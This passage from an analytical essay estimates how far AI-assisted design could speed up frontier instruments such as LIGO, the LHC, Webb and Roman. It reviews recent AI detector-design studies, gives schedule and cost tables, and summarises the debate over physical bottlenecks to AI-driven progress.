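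The time saved grew with the size of the grid. A single cell, with 29 parameters, took 54 minutes instead of 70 to reach the same sensitivity. A three-by-three grid, with 169 parameters, took about 3.4 hours instead of 32 and needed 2.2 million runs of Finesse instead of 25.6 million. Some of the time saved came from running the network on graphics processors, which Finesse cannot use. The test was also easier than Urania's task, because Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues fixed the direction of each beam splitter and the position of the detector in advance, and did not try to beat LIGO.

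Language models can improve the search method itself. Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT for Science*, gave AI agents a library of 15,409 earlier detector designs and let them decide where a search should start and how it should proceed. The agents settled on a kind of tournament that evaluates 64 starting points, runs eight chosen for quality and variety for three minutes each, continues with two, and spends the remaining time on one. They also modified a standard optimizer to take large steps early and smaller ones as time runs out.

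Feng and colleagues tested the method on eight layouts that the agents had not seen. With the same computing time, its average score was 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best conventional optimizer (lower is better). This 55% reduction in score does not mean that the detectors were 55% more sensitive. In one example, the method effectively switched off three optical branches, leaving a detector that was both simpler and better.

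Some design choices, such as which material to use, are hard to express as continuous numbers. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) makes these choices with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the scores of its earlier attempts. It combines this with continuous optimization, but simulates the interferometer only in broad outline.

### Particle detectors

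Krenn and colleagues expect their approach to work wherever a problem has very many possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear measure of success. Particle detectors are good candidates because physicists already simulate in detail how particles pass through matter.

*Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues, 2026) traces machine learning in detector design back to 2017, when physicists optimized a magnetic shield for the SHiP experiment. In 2020 another group applied the same method, Bayesian optimization, to detectors for the proposed Electron–Ion Collider in the United States. These detectors identify fast particles by the rings of light the particles produce. Bayesian optimization uses the designs simulated so far to predict which new design is most worth simulating next, so it suits problems where each simulation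 is slow. People usually have to settle the detector's basic structure first.

Zoccheddu and colleagues tested whether language models could also make structural choices, using two simplified problems. One was to place sensor layers of different thicknesses in a calorimeter, which measures a particle's energy by stopping it in dense material. The other was to place tracking stations in a spectrometer, which measures momentum from how far a magnet bends a particle's path. The models received the rules and the best designs so far, and proposed up to 350 designs each. In some runs, a conventional optimizer then adjusted the positions of the layers or stations.

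The table gives the measurement error in percent for evenly spaced sensors, for a language model with and without the optimizer, and for a reinforcement-learning program from an earlier study. The language model is Gemini 2.5 Pro for the calorimeter and GPT-OSS-120B for the spectrometer.

| Measurement | Evenly spaced | Language model | Language model and optimizer | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
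| Energy of hadrons (particles made of quarks), 50 GeV | 32.1 | 26.6 | 25.1 | 24.3 |
| Energy of hadrons, 100 GeV | 25.2 | 20.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Momentum, 10 GeV | 5.76 | 4.05 | 3.74 | 3.49 |
| Momentum, 100 GeV | 13.27 | 9.23 | 7.98 | 7.95 |

The language models easily beat even spacing without training on the task, and with the optimizer they nearly matched reinforcement learning. But the combination was not reliable. For the calorimeter, GPT-OSS-120B with the optimizer produced a design with an error of 52% for hadrons at 100 GeV, twice that of even spacing. Even spacing is also a weak baseline, since an experienced detector designer would presumably do better. People defined the problem and the score, and wrote a program to correct invalid proposals. Without that program, Zoccheddu and colleagues say, most simulations would have been of designs that broke the rules.

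Hill and Ryoo (2026), in *GRACE*, gave an AI agent more of the work. Their agent reads a written request or a published paper, builds a simplified simulation of the detector, tries out changes and writes a report. In one test, the agent received a request for a detector that identifies muons, which pass through thick iron, while stopping pions. It compared three designs in 2.6 hours. Thickening each iron layer from 20 to 30 centimeters made the detector 7.4 times as good at rejecting pions, but less precise in measuring the energy muons deposit.

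The agent also got a strange result for pions in a cylindrical design. It noted this but did not investigate, so the cause could be real physics or a simulation error. It tested particles only up to 50 GeV, although the request was for 100 GeV.

In another test, the agent designed a calorimeter and chose lead tungstate crystals arranged in towers that point toward the collision. Hill and Ryoo note that CMS, one of the LHC's large detectors, uses the same material and arrangement. The match is weak evidence of design skill, because their request had mentioned CMS's choice as an example. They report that the average error fell from 2.26% with a single block to 1.38% with the towers, a reduction of 38.7%. But the block's errors at the three energies they list average 1.91%, which would make the reduction about 28%. The single block had a lower error than the towers at the highest of those energies.

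In *Agentic AI Detector Co-design and Optimization in Vertically Integrated Full Simulations* (2026), Chung, Wu and colleagues worked with a more realistic design, the crystal calorimeter of a detector proposed for future colliders. A language model, Claude Fable 5.1, chose the width of the crystals, the length of their front section and an offset in the direction they point. It proposed 48 combinations per run, in four rounds of up to 12, and received the simulated results after each round.

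Three separate runs all arrived at crystals 5 centimeters wide with a front section of 10 centimeters, matching the best combination in a larger set of simulations that the researchers used as a check. The offset differed between runs, but it made no measurable difference within the range the researchers chose. Chung and colleagues conclude that the model needed fewer simulations than trying every combination, but they do not compare it with a human designer or say how much time it saved.

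People made the main decisions before the search began, including which values the model could choose and how to weigh performance against cost. The score divided the signal-to-noise ratio by the cost raised to the power of 0.35. A detector that costs twice as much therefore needs a signal-to-noise ratio at least 2^0.35, or about 1.27, times as high to score as well. A different exponent could have led to a different detector. Chung and colleagues describe their work as groundwork for the first detector designed entirely by AI.

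### A design that reached the laboratory

A computer-designed experiment has worked in hardware, but on a much smaller scale. It concerns entanglement, in which two particles share one quantum state even when they are far apart. In the early 1990s Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues showed how to entangle two photons that had never interacted. Their method starts with two entangled pairs and measures one photon from each pair together, which leaves the other two entangled.

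In 2021 Krenn's group began using a program called PyTheus to design such experiments. As with the interferometers, the program starts with a very general setup and adjusts its parameters until the result matches a target. When Krenn's student Sören Arlt used it to find the best way to entangle photons that had never interacted, it produced a simpler arrangement than Zeilinger's, based on ideas from a different area of optics. Krenn told Quanta that he had been "convinced that it must be wrong", but a separate mathematical analysis confirmed the design. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and it worked.

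The group therefore went from first using the program to a working experiment in less than four years. Krenn and Champion write that laboratories have carried out many other experiments designed by their software. These setups fit on a laboratory table, so they don't need most of the construction and commissioning that a gravitational-wave detector does.

### Has any instrument arrived sooner?

The clearest measured saving is in the search for good settings. On the largest grid that Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues timed, their neural network was about nine times as fast as the older program, but they did not compare it with a person. Hill and Ryoo report 2.6 hours for a first simulation study, which is probably much less than a physicist would need, though they did not time a physicist. Software has also found layouts for gravitational-wave detectors that people had missed for decades, but this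 is hard to express as time saved.

None of these projects reports an earlier completion date for any instrument. Nobody has built the new interferometer layouts, so they cannot have brought a completion date forward yet. They are also unlikely to affect LIGO-India, whose main components already exist.

Even Adhikari's estimate for LIGO is about its sensitivity, not its schedule. LIGO's noise was still well above the planned level at the first detection, so the layout was not limiting its sensitivity. A layout that was 10 or 15% better would have detected more events, but the detectors would probably not have been ready any earlier.

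## How much of each schedule was design, and what faster design would save

Until AI brings an instrument forward, the best evidence about how much time it could save comes from projects like these four:

| | LIGO | LHC | Webb | Roman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First workable concept | 1972 | March 1984 | September 1989 | 2010 |
| Approval | May 1990 | December 1994 | July 2008 | February 2020 |
| Start of construction | July 1994 | By 1998 | April 2010 | September 2021 |
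| First operation | October 2000 (lock) | September 2008 (beams) | December 2021 (launch) | August 2026 (launch) |
| First major result | September 2015 | July 2012 | July 2022 | December 2026 (planned) |
| Years from concept to result | 43 | 28 | 33 | 16 |
| Cost | About $500 million | About 6.5 billion francs | $9.7 billion | Up to $4.3 billion |
| The cost includes | Construction of both generations and associated research | CERN's staff and its share of the detectors and computing | Development and five years of operation | Development, operation and the coronagraph |
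| The cost excludes | Operation, most research grants, and partners' equipment | The tunnel and most outside contributions | The rocket, and European and Canadian contributions | The original cost of the surplus telescope |

For the two space telescopes, the table dates construction from the critical design review, although factories had already made some parts. Roman's last date is still a plan. NASA will show the first images at a scientific meeting, according to *NASA Invites Media, Public to View Roman Telescope's First Images* (Taveau, 2026).

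The LHC's total would be much higher if it included operating costs. Running the collider cost about 1.1 billion francs a year from 2009 to 2012, according to CERN, so finding the Higgs boson cost another 3 to 4 billion. CERN's *LHC the guide* (2017) gives the combined cost of all the detectors as about 1.5 billion francs. This figure probably covers only materials, in which case CERN paid about a third of it.

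### LIGO's 43 years

LIGO's chronology gives exact months for most of the project's milestones from 1989 onward:

| Period | Years | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 to 1979 | About 7 | Early prototypes and the search for funding |
| 1979 to December 1989 | About 10 | Prototypes, studies and the construction proposal |
| December 1989 to July 1994 | 4.6 | Approval, funding and changes of management |
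| July 1994 to November 1999 | 5.3 | Construction |
| November 1999 to November 2005 | 6.0 | Commissioning to design sensitivity |
| November 2005 to October 2010 | 4.9 | Searches with the original detectors and production of new parts |
| October 2010 to September 2015 | 4.9 | Installation and commissioning of Advanced LIGO |

If a superhuman designer had handed over the 1989 proposal in 1972, LIGO would have skipped the 17 years before the proposal and taken about 26 years instead of 43. The project would have gone roughly 1.7 times as fast, with its first detection in about 1998.

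That estimate of the time faster design would save is generous. Weiss spent several of those 17 years looking for money, and a better design might not have helped him get it any sooner. LIGO would also have needed its suppliers to deliver everything 17 years earlier. Its first 10-watt laser arrived for testing in August 1997, so the faster schedule would have required one in 1980.

LIGO's later chronology gives March 2005 as the date of design sensitivity. Using that date moves eight months from commissioning to the searches and does not change the speed-up.

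### A narrow and a broad estimate

How much time a perfect designer would save depends on whether prototyping counts as design. The narrow estimates below exclude it, and the broad ones include it. The broad estimates require the much stronger assumption that the designer could predict how new hardware would behave without building it.

None of the projects published a schedule that separates thinking from prototype work, so the speed-ups below are rough estimates based on dated milestones. The narrow estimates assume that thinking took a quarter of any phase that combined the two. This seems about right for the LHC dipoles, since most of each two-year round went to making and testing a magnet. For LIGO, the assumption gives about four years of thinking, and Vogt's team spent two to three years on the construction proposal alone.

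For Webb and Roman, both estimates also include the detailed design between NASA's official commitment and the critical design review, which took 21 months for Webb and 19 for Roman.

| Project | Period | Narrow: years saved | Narrow: speed-up | Broad: years saved | Broad: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO | 43 years, concept to detection | 4 | 1.1 | 17 | 1.7 |
| LHC dipoles | 18 years, first research to last magnets | 2.5 | 1.2 | 10 | 2.3 |
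| Whole LHC | 28 years, concept to Higgs boson | 2.5 | 1.1 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Webb | 19 years, contract to launch | 3 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Roman | 10.5 years, formal start to launch | 2.6 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 2.1 |

If thinking took up half of the mixed phases instead of a quarter, the narrow speed-ups would still be well below 2, ranging from about 1.2 for the whole LHC to 1.5 for Roman.

For the dipoles, the broad estimate removes only the 10 years that Rossi gives for research and prototypes. It keeps the next five years because the factories spent them training workers and starting production, which a designer could not have done for them. Removing those five years as well would leave three years and give a sixfold speed-up.

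The estimate for the whole LHC is probably too high, because LEP occupied the tunnel until 2000. In 1996 CERN planned to start the LHC in 2005, about five years after closing LEP. If refitting the tunnel and installing the machine needed those five years, having the magnets ready when LEP closed could have moved the first research data from 2010 to 2005 at best. That would save five years instead of 10 and reduce the broad speed-up from 1.6 to about 1.2.

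### Other start dates and overlapping phases

An earlier start date raises the speed-up if the added years count as design, and lowers it if they count as waiting. For LIGO, counting from the Soviet proposal of the early 1960s gives a lead time of about 53 years. Removing the years before the 1989 proposal leaves 26, so the speed-up rises to 2. Counting from the first NSF funding in 1979 instead gives a speed-up of about 1.4.

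The choice of start date matters even more for Webb. About 32 years passed between the 1989 workshop and the launch, and only about 11.5 of them came after the critical design review. Removing all the time before that review gives a speed-up of 2.8 if we count from the workshop, compared with 1.7 if we count from the 2002 contract. But much of the larger gain comes from treating Webb's first decade as design, although the project was mostly waiting for money and a decision during those years.

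Counting from 2010 has the opposite effect on Roman, lowering the broad speed-up from 2.1 to 1.5, if the added years count as waiting. The period grows from 10.5 years to 16, but the time saved stays at 5.6 years. Counting all the added years as waiting slightly understates the speed-up, because engineers were already checking the inherited telescope during some of them.

The gain is usually smaller than the table suggests because the phases overlap. CERN prepared the tooling for the dipoles while it was still developing the magnets. If the design had been ready at once, the tooling would have needed time of its own. If that had taken two years, the 18 years would have shrunk to 10 instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.8 instead of 2.3.

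Webb's phases overlapped too. When NASA approved construction in 2008, some major parts of the telescope had already passed their preliminary design reviews, while the project had postponed work on the spacecraft, as the Independent Comprehensive Review Panel noted. Finishing the remaining designs immediately would have saved less than the full 21 months, because factories were already working on other parts.

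LIGO continued design and testing after submitting its proposal. It started engineering work on the vacuum system in summer 1993 and signed the contracts to build it in fall 1995. If this work delayed the project for that whole period, removing it would save two more years and raise the broad speed-up from 1.7 to 1.8. But the first of those years coincided with the funding freeze, when faster design might have made no difference. The 40-meter prototype first ran with LIGO's optical layout in September 1998, when the buildings at Hanford had already been in use for a year.

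### What design cost

Design's share of the money is even harder to find than its share of the time. A funding summary that LIGO prepared in 1998 divides $372.9 million as follows:

| Task | Million dollars, through 2001 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 272.1 | 73% |
| Operations | 68.7 | 18% |
| Research and development for the first detectors | 20.0 | 5% |
| Research on advanced detectors | 12.1 | 3% |

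Research therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the total, although the table probably leaves out most of the NSF's grants from the 1980s. Construction spending also includes some design. LIGO's 1996 budget lists $49.1 million for facility design and construction and $34.1 million for interferometer design and fabrication, but doesn't give the cost of design separately for either.

The same budget included $110.6 million for the vacuum equipment, beam tubes and concrete enclosures. By November 2000, their estimated final cost was $110.4 million, according to LIGO's cost report. These items cost more than three times as much as all the research in the 1998 summary. Better design could have reduced their cost only by changing what contractors had to build.

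For the other instruments, the available figures cover different kinds of work:

- LHC: developing the magnets cost about $140 million, by Roser and colleagues' count. That is roughly 3% of what CERN spent on the machine and experimental areas.
- Webb: NASA spent more than $1.5 billion before approving construction, which is over 15% of the final cost. Most of this paid for the new technology.
- Roman: development accounts for about $3.3 billion of the $4.3 billion total in GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review of the agency's large projects. The other billion covers operation as well as the work before NASA's commitment, so early design and technology cost less than a quarter of the total.

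Even if all this early work had been free, no project's cost would have fallen by more than about a quarter. If the thinking alone had been free, the saving would probably have been a few percent for the LHC and LIGO and somewhat more for the telescopes, whose detailed design continued after the official commitment.

### Why time costs more than designers

Finishing a project earlier can save much more than the designers' salaries, because the project pays all its other staff until it ends. By AIP's figures, each of the three years added to LIGO's construction schedule in 1994 cost $12.2 million, so two of those years cost more than the $20 million research budget for the first detectors.

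The cost of delay varies widely among recent NASA projects. GAO reports that a seven-month delay to Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts around the moon, cost $261 million, or about $37 million a month, close to Webb's $34.7 million a month in 2018. IMAP, a much smaller spacecraft that studies particles from the sun, launched three months early in 2025 with $22.2 million of its development money unspent, or about $7 million for each month it was early.

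But the years that a faster designer could most easily remove are often the least expensive. In 1987 the NSF was giving LIGO about $4 million a year, a third of the later cost of each additional year of construction. Webb cost roughly $20 million a month before NASA approved construction, well below the rate in 2018. Removing a year from the start of a project saves little more than that year's research budget, while preventing a design mistake that would delay the final tests could save far more.

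CERN's member states paid largely fixed annual contributions, so finishing the LHC earlier would not have lowered them. It would have freed money for other research and reduced the interest on CERN's loans. NASA has more reason to hurry, and the panel that reviewed Webb in 2010 concluded that launching as early as was safe would cost the least.

### How typical these projects are

Average cost growth for NASA's large projects is much closer to Roman's than to Webb's. GAO's 2026 review covers 18 projects that were in development, with combined original budgets of $28.7 billion. Their costs had grown by $4.7 billion, or 16.5%, and their delays totaled 14 years, or about nine months each. While Webb was still under construction, the Associated Press (2019) reported cost growth of more than 27% and an average delay of 13 months.

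In ordinary construction, *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) found an average overrun that was also 16.5%, but individual projects ranged from 40% under budget to 164% over.

| Project or group | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| LIGO, first generation | 40% | About 4 years |
| LHC | 18% | About 5 years |
| Webb | 95% | 7.5 years |
| Roman | 10% | 2 months early |
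| NASA projects in development, 2026 | 16.5% | 9 months on average |
| NASA's major projects, 2019 | More than 27% | 13 months on average |
| Dutch transport projects | 16.5% on average | No figure |

These percentages use different baselines. LIGO's cost growth compares the $212 million first agreed with the cost in the 1994 plan, and its delay runs from the date projected in 1992 for the first search to the actual first search in 2002. The LHC's cost figure counts only the 2001 overrun on items in the original LHC budget, and its delay runs from the 2005 start that CERN planned in 1996 to the first research in 2010.

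Overruns are also unevenly distributed, which an average doesn't show. Orion accounted for almost three-quarters of the $4.7 billion, and the other 17 projects together were less than 6% over budget. Some of their good results may not last, because two had only just set their baselines and several that reported no growth were under review, paused or canceled.

GAO's *NASA* (2025) covers 53 major projects that had finished development or reached its last phase since 2009. Of these, 23 (43%) had overruns of at least 15%, the level that NASA must report to Congress. Three projects connected with the Artemis moon program accounted for almost half of the combined overruns. Similarly, the combined overruns of NASA's current projects fell by almost $5 billion when Webb launched and left the list, and GAO (2023) identifies its departure as a key factor.

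Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the journalist Dan Gardner report worse results. In a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club, they write that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% do both and deliver the promised benefits. Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that their database contains more than 16,000 projects, from computer systems to dams and the Olympic Games. Few of these resemble a gravitational-wave detector, and the summary counts any overrun, whereas GAO's threshold is 15%. By Flyvbjerg and Gardner's standard, Roman finished on time but over budget, and the other three missed both targets.

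Frontier instruments probably do worse than the average NASA project, because the largest and most complex projects cause most of the overruns. But LIGO, the LHC and Webb are a biased sample. Their long delays helped make them famous, so they may overstate how late such instruments usually are. All three also worked, so the sample leaves out failures such as the Superconducting Super Collider. Of the 52 completed NASA projects that GAO lists since 2009, three ended in cancellation and two never reached orbit. The White House's 2026 budget request proposed canceling 19 of the 36 major projects NASA had at the time, although Congress largely maintained the agency's funding.

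It is hard to say whether this selection raises or lowers the estimated speed-ups. Famous instruments tend to need a lot of new technology, which adds years of prototyping and raises the broad estimate. They also tend to have funding and political delays, which make design a smaller part of the schedule. A more routine spacecraft might need less new technology and have fewer of these delays.

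## Whether a superhuman designer could shorten the other phases

The estimates so far assume that factories, test crews and governments work at their usual pace. A good enough designer might shorten that work by needing fewer tests or by specifying parts that are easier to make. *If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that intelligence can get around many slow physical steps. Other writers who expect a lot from AI think the physical world will limit it more.

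### The case for getting around slow experiments

If Anyone Builds It begins with a concession. Suppose a grocery trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. With a car ten times as fast as the horse, the trip takes 1.2 hours, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. This is the same arithmetic as for design's share of a schedule. But the supplement considers the comparison too gloomy, because a thinker can also look for ways to avoid waiting for experiments:

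- Use old data. Mercury's orbit already supported Einstein's theory of gravity before astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919.
- Find a faster test, or run many quick and less reliable tests at the same time.
- Combine several experiments in one, even if the results then take an enormous amount of analysis to untangle.
- Build equipment that performs the experiments faster.
- Build something that works whichever way the answer turns out. By the supplement's account, engineers gave GPS satellites two clock settings, one that assumed Einstein was right and one that did not.

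*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument for technology as a whole. It argues that if experiments become the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labor to designing the best ones and analyzing their results. The paper considers a century of technological progress within a decade more likely than not, but expects slower gains in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as high-energy particle physics. Its case also rests partly on average progress across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in particle physics. A single instrument can't benefit from this averaging because it can't be finished until the slowest of its essential parts is ready.

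The example of Mercury's orbit has a similar weakness. A theory of gravity applies everywhere, so old observations can test it. The quality of a soldered joint is specific to that joint, so there are no data on it until someone makes the joint and measures it. Such data existed before the LHC's 2008 failure, but nobody examined them in time.

Economists have a formula for how far one input can replace another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

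Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of progress, K the physical input, L the amount of thinking, α the weight of the physical input, and ρ a measure of how easily thinking replaces hardware. K and L both start at 1. If ρ is negative, progress can never go faster than α^(1/ρ), however much thinking is added. With ρ = −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, in which thinking cannot replace hardware at all.

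For a project in which design is 30% of the work, α is 0.7 and the ceiling depends on ρ as follows:

| ρ | Where the value comes from | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Amdahl's law | 1.4 |
| −0.4 | An estimate for American manufacturing | 2.4 |
| −0.2 | The low end of Forethought's range for AI research | 5.9 |

Forethought expects thinking to replace hardware more easily in AI research than in manufacturing. AI researchers can run smaller experiments and improve every part of their software, while a washing-machine manufacturer has no obvious equivalent. Scientific instruments are probably in between. Physicists also build short magnets and small interferometers, but some of CERN's long magnets failed after the short ones had worked.

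None of these ceilings is firm. The economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by only about a factor of two, and a superhuman designer would change it by much more. Estimated bottlenecks also tend to be weaker over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize around whatever is abundant.

### The Human Genome Project

The main historical example in If Anyone Builds It is the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 to read the 3 billion letters of human DNA. According to the supplement, it was supposed to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment.

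The date and the budget agree with the official announcement. According to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), from NHGRI, the American institute that helped lead the project, Congress had expected the work to cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and to finish by the end of 2005. It ended in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion. The saving is less certain in a later NHGRI fact sheet, *Human Genome Project*, which says that exact accounting was difficult, especially across funders in several countries, and that most people consider $3 billion close to the true cost.

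The claim about the last two years is only partly right. By June 2000, almost three years before it finished, the project had a draft covering 90% of the genome. But only 28% of that draft met the standard for finished sequence, so most of the correcting and joining did come late.

How early the project finished also depends on the definition of "finished". *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998) moved the target from 2005 to 2003. Goodman reports in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* that the plan counted the sequence as complete if it covered the part that scientists could reliably copy and read with the technology of the time. The 2003 version covered 92% of the genome. Another consortium filled the remaining gaps in March 2022, almost 19 years later.

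Competition may also have helped, since two companies had announced in 1998 that they would sequence the genome themselves. Francis Collins, who led the American project, said this had a "crystallizing effect", but that the public laboratories could have met the earlier date anyway. In any case, finishing two and a half years early made the project only 1.2 times as fast as planned.

Sequencing is also much more repetitive than building an instrument. Twenty centers could work in parallel, and any improvement in method applied to all the DNA they had not yet read. If a team reads a tenth of a genome and then finds a method ten times as fast, the other nine-tenths will take less time than the first tenth did. A better way to make a telescope mirror doesn't help a telescope whose only mirror is already made. The closest parallel among the instruments is the production of the LHC's 1,232 dipoles,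 which became much faster as the factories gained practice.

The gaps in the genome are a better comparison for a frontier instrument. NHGRI wrote in 2003 that closing them would take individual research projects and new technologies, rather than more work on an industrial scale. Closing them took 19 years, though this may partly reflect low priority, since the gaps seemed to contain very few genes.

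### The case for limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on the potential benefits of powerful AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. His example of a lack of data is particle physics, where there are plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help particle physicists drastically, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

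He also argues that experiments and hardware design need a certain number of repetitions, because some things cannot be worked out by logic. That suggests a simple lower limit:

shortest development time = number of rounds × time per round

Amodei still expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can order materials and direct laboratory staff. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year. In the long run, he expects AI to find ways around most of the limits, for example by inventing new kinds of experiment.

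His reasons for optimism about biology don't apply well to large instruments. He thinks a few discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, that many of those discoveries don't depend on one another, and that small teams with little funding often make them. LIGO needed its lasers, mirrors, suspensions and vacuum system to work at the same time, and no small team could have paid for them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more skeptical in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main claim is that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if AI methods improve without limit. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of road tests. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of what an organization knows is not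 written down.

Some of this applies to instruments better than the rest. The experiments they consider hardest to speed up involve people, such as drug trials and tests of economic policies, whereas testing a magnet harms nobody. But unwritten knowledge mattered a lot at the magnet factories, where defective coils reappeared after new workers took over the winding.

In a reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive within a few months. It argues that AI needed decades because it learned too little from each hour on the road, and that future systems may learn more. It acknowledges extra barriers where AI needs robots and refitted factories, but considers them surmountable. For an instrument, learning more from each prototype would reduce the number of prototypes needed but not the time it takes to build each one.

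In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy names "$10 billion telescopes" among the infrastructure that AI does little to speed up. He treats verification, such as proving that an aircraft is safe, as a separate bottleneck. He applies Amdahl's law to whole fields, which gives a maximum speed-up of 10 times in pure mathematics if AI can address 90% of the work, and 1.4 times in commercial aviation if it can address only 30%. The percentages are guesses, and he concedes that they could change if AI creates tools that remove some of the physical bottlenecks.

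Everyone in this debate accepts that fast thinking has some use even without more experiments, and that experiments are still necessary. They disagree about how many rounds of experiments a better thinker could skip and how short the remaining rounds could be, which depends on what the project is building.

### Prototypes and mistakes

CERN's 10 years of research on the dipoles allowed about five two-year rounds of building and testing magnets. A better designer could have tested more designs in each round. Engineers had to choose between aluminum and steel collars, two cable widths and two sizes of opening for the beam. Testing every combination would have taken eight magnets, which CERN could have built at the same time. If that round and another to confirm the best design had been enough, the research would have taken about four years.

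Four years is the best case. CERN didn't have the staff to build eight long prototypes at once, and parallel tests reveal only faults visible at the stage being tested. For example, some faults in the High-Luminosity magnets appeared only at full length.

In LIGO's case, a more thorough designer might have added scattered light to Weiss's list of noise sources without building a prototype, because physicists already understood it well in 1972. But the missing data on ground motion had to come from measurements.

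Catching mistakes earlier is more promising, because many of them show up in documents. An AI could have compared Webb's cleaning procedure with the valve manufacturer's instructions, or noticed that the lock nuts on the sunshield covers would not lock. The solvent, wiring and fastener mistakes delayed Webb by up to 8.75 months in total. At the 2018 rate of spending, a few hours of checking could have saved about $300 million. But Webb launched 90 months late, so avoiding all three mistakes would have shortened the delay by less than a tenth.

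An AI also needs a way to see the hardware. The holes that workers accidentally drilled in the LHC's cryogenic line were not in any drawing, and the inspector of Webb's faulty wiring relied on what the technician said. More cameras and sensors would help catch such mistakes if the project installed them before the fault was buried inside the machine.

### Factories and commissioning

Designers can make a part easier to manufacture by giving it looser tolerances, as CERN did when it switched to steel collars. A superhuman designer could look for such changes throughout an instrument, and could arrange a telescope so that crews can reach a broken valve without taking the spacecraft apart. What the instrument has to do limits these changes. The LHC's dipoles, for instance, had to be nearly identical whatever their design, and sturdier or more accessible spacecraft parts may be heavier.

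A project that needs many copies of a part can open more factories, but the workers in each new one have to learn the job from the beginning. At the learning rates measured for the LHC dipoles, doubling the number of factories raises the average labor per magnet by 18 to 25%, because each factory makes half as many. If each workforce stays the same size, production time falls to 59 to 63% of what it was, not to half. Six factories would therefore have needed a little under two years for the main run, which took three factories three years.

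That assumes enough cable and other components for six factories, and CERN had trouble supplying three. Extra production lines also wouldn't shorten the work on a one-off part or the final assembly of a single spacecraft such as Webb.

A superhuman designer may help most during commissioning. At LIGO, this phase consisted largely of studying data, changing something and studying the data again. An AI could follow every sensor at once and suggest the most informative change. Advanced LIGO started up much faster than the original LIGO, which shows how much experience and better parts can shorten the work.

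Even so, measuring noise takes time. A large change shows up within minutes, but measuring the noise at a given frequency to within 1% takes about 10,000 independent samples, because the random error falls with the square root of their number. To distinguish frequencies 0.1 hertz apart, each sample must last 10 seconds, so the whole measurement takes about 28 hours. Some faults also require new hardware, such as the system that counteracts ground motion at Livingston.

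### Cheaper instruments and willing funders

A designer could save far more time by answering the same question with a smaller machine. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson with the LHC running at 4 TeV per beam, which required a dipole field of only about 4.8 teslas. Short model dipoles had reached about 8 teslas by 1993 without superfluid helium, so magnets for a machine of that energy would have been much easier to make.

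But nobody knew the Higgs boson's mass when CERN chose the field. The smaller machine might have missed a much heavier Higgs, and physicists also wanted to look for other particles. A superhuman designer could have worked out the cheapest machine for each possible mass, but would still have needed the data to know which mass was right.

People have found cheaper ways to build instruments before. CERN reused a tunnel and made up for lower energy with more collisions, and NASA accepted a surplus telescope. An AI might find more. But a gravitational-wave detector can shrink only so far, because shorter arms change length by less and so give a smaller signal.

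Persuading funders sooner could save even more time, since LIGO waited years for approval and money. Sometimes a clever plan breaks a deadlock, as CERN's 1994 proposal to leave out a third of the LHC's magnets did. A designer who can make trustworthy cost estimates and answer technical objections might get a decision sooner. But an honest estimate can also lose votes, as Llewellyn Smith feared with the LHC's 1993 estimate.

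Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interest, while the AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to influence bureaucracies enough to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction may not apply to funding instruments, because paying for one may well be in a country's interest. It does fit Germany's cut to its CERN payments in 1996, because a more persuasive case for the LHC would not have reduced the cost of reunification.

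### What the AI is allowed to control

The possible savings depend on how much the AI controls. If it only does the design work, the histories of the four projects suggest a speed-up by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 when prototyping takes as long as usual, and about 2 when the AI doesn't need prototypes.

An AI that also managed the project and had ample money could order parts early, run extra shifts and keep a proper reserve, so it would not have to postpone work as Webb's managers did. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output would rise about tenfold within a few years if AI directed human workers throughout the economy. This figure is rounded from 12, the product of a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organizations and another doubling from more people doing manual work.

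A single project would gain less. With a tenfold increase in output, factories would make ten times as many magnets a year, but each magnet might take nearly as long as before. Doubling the number of manual workers would also help little with jobs that only a few specialists can do. The LHC's fastest magnet factory beat its contract by only about a fifth, even with many extra workers.

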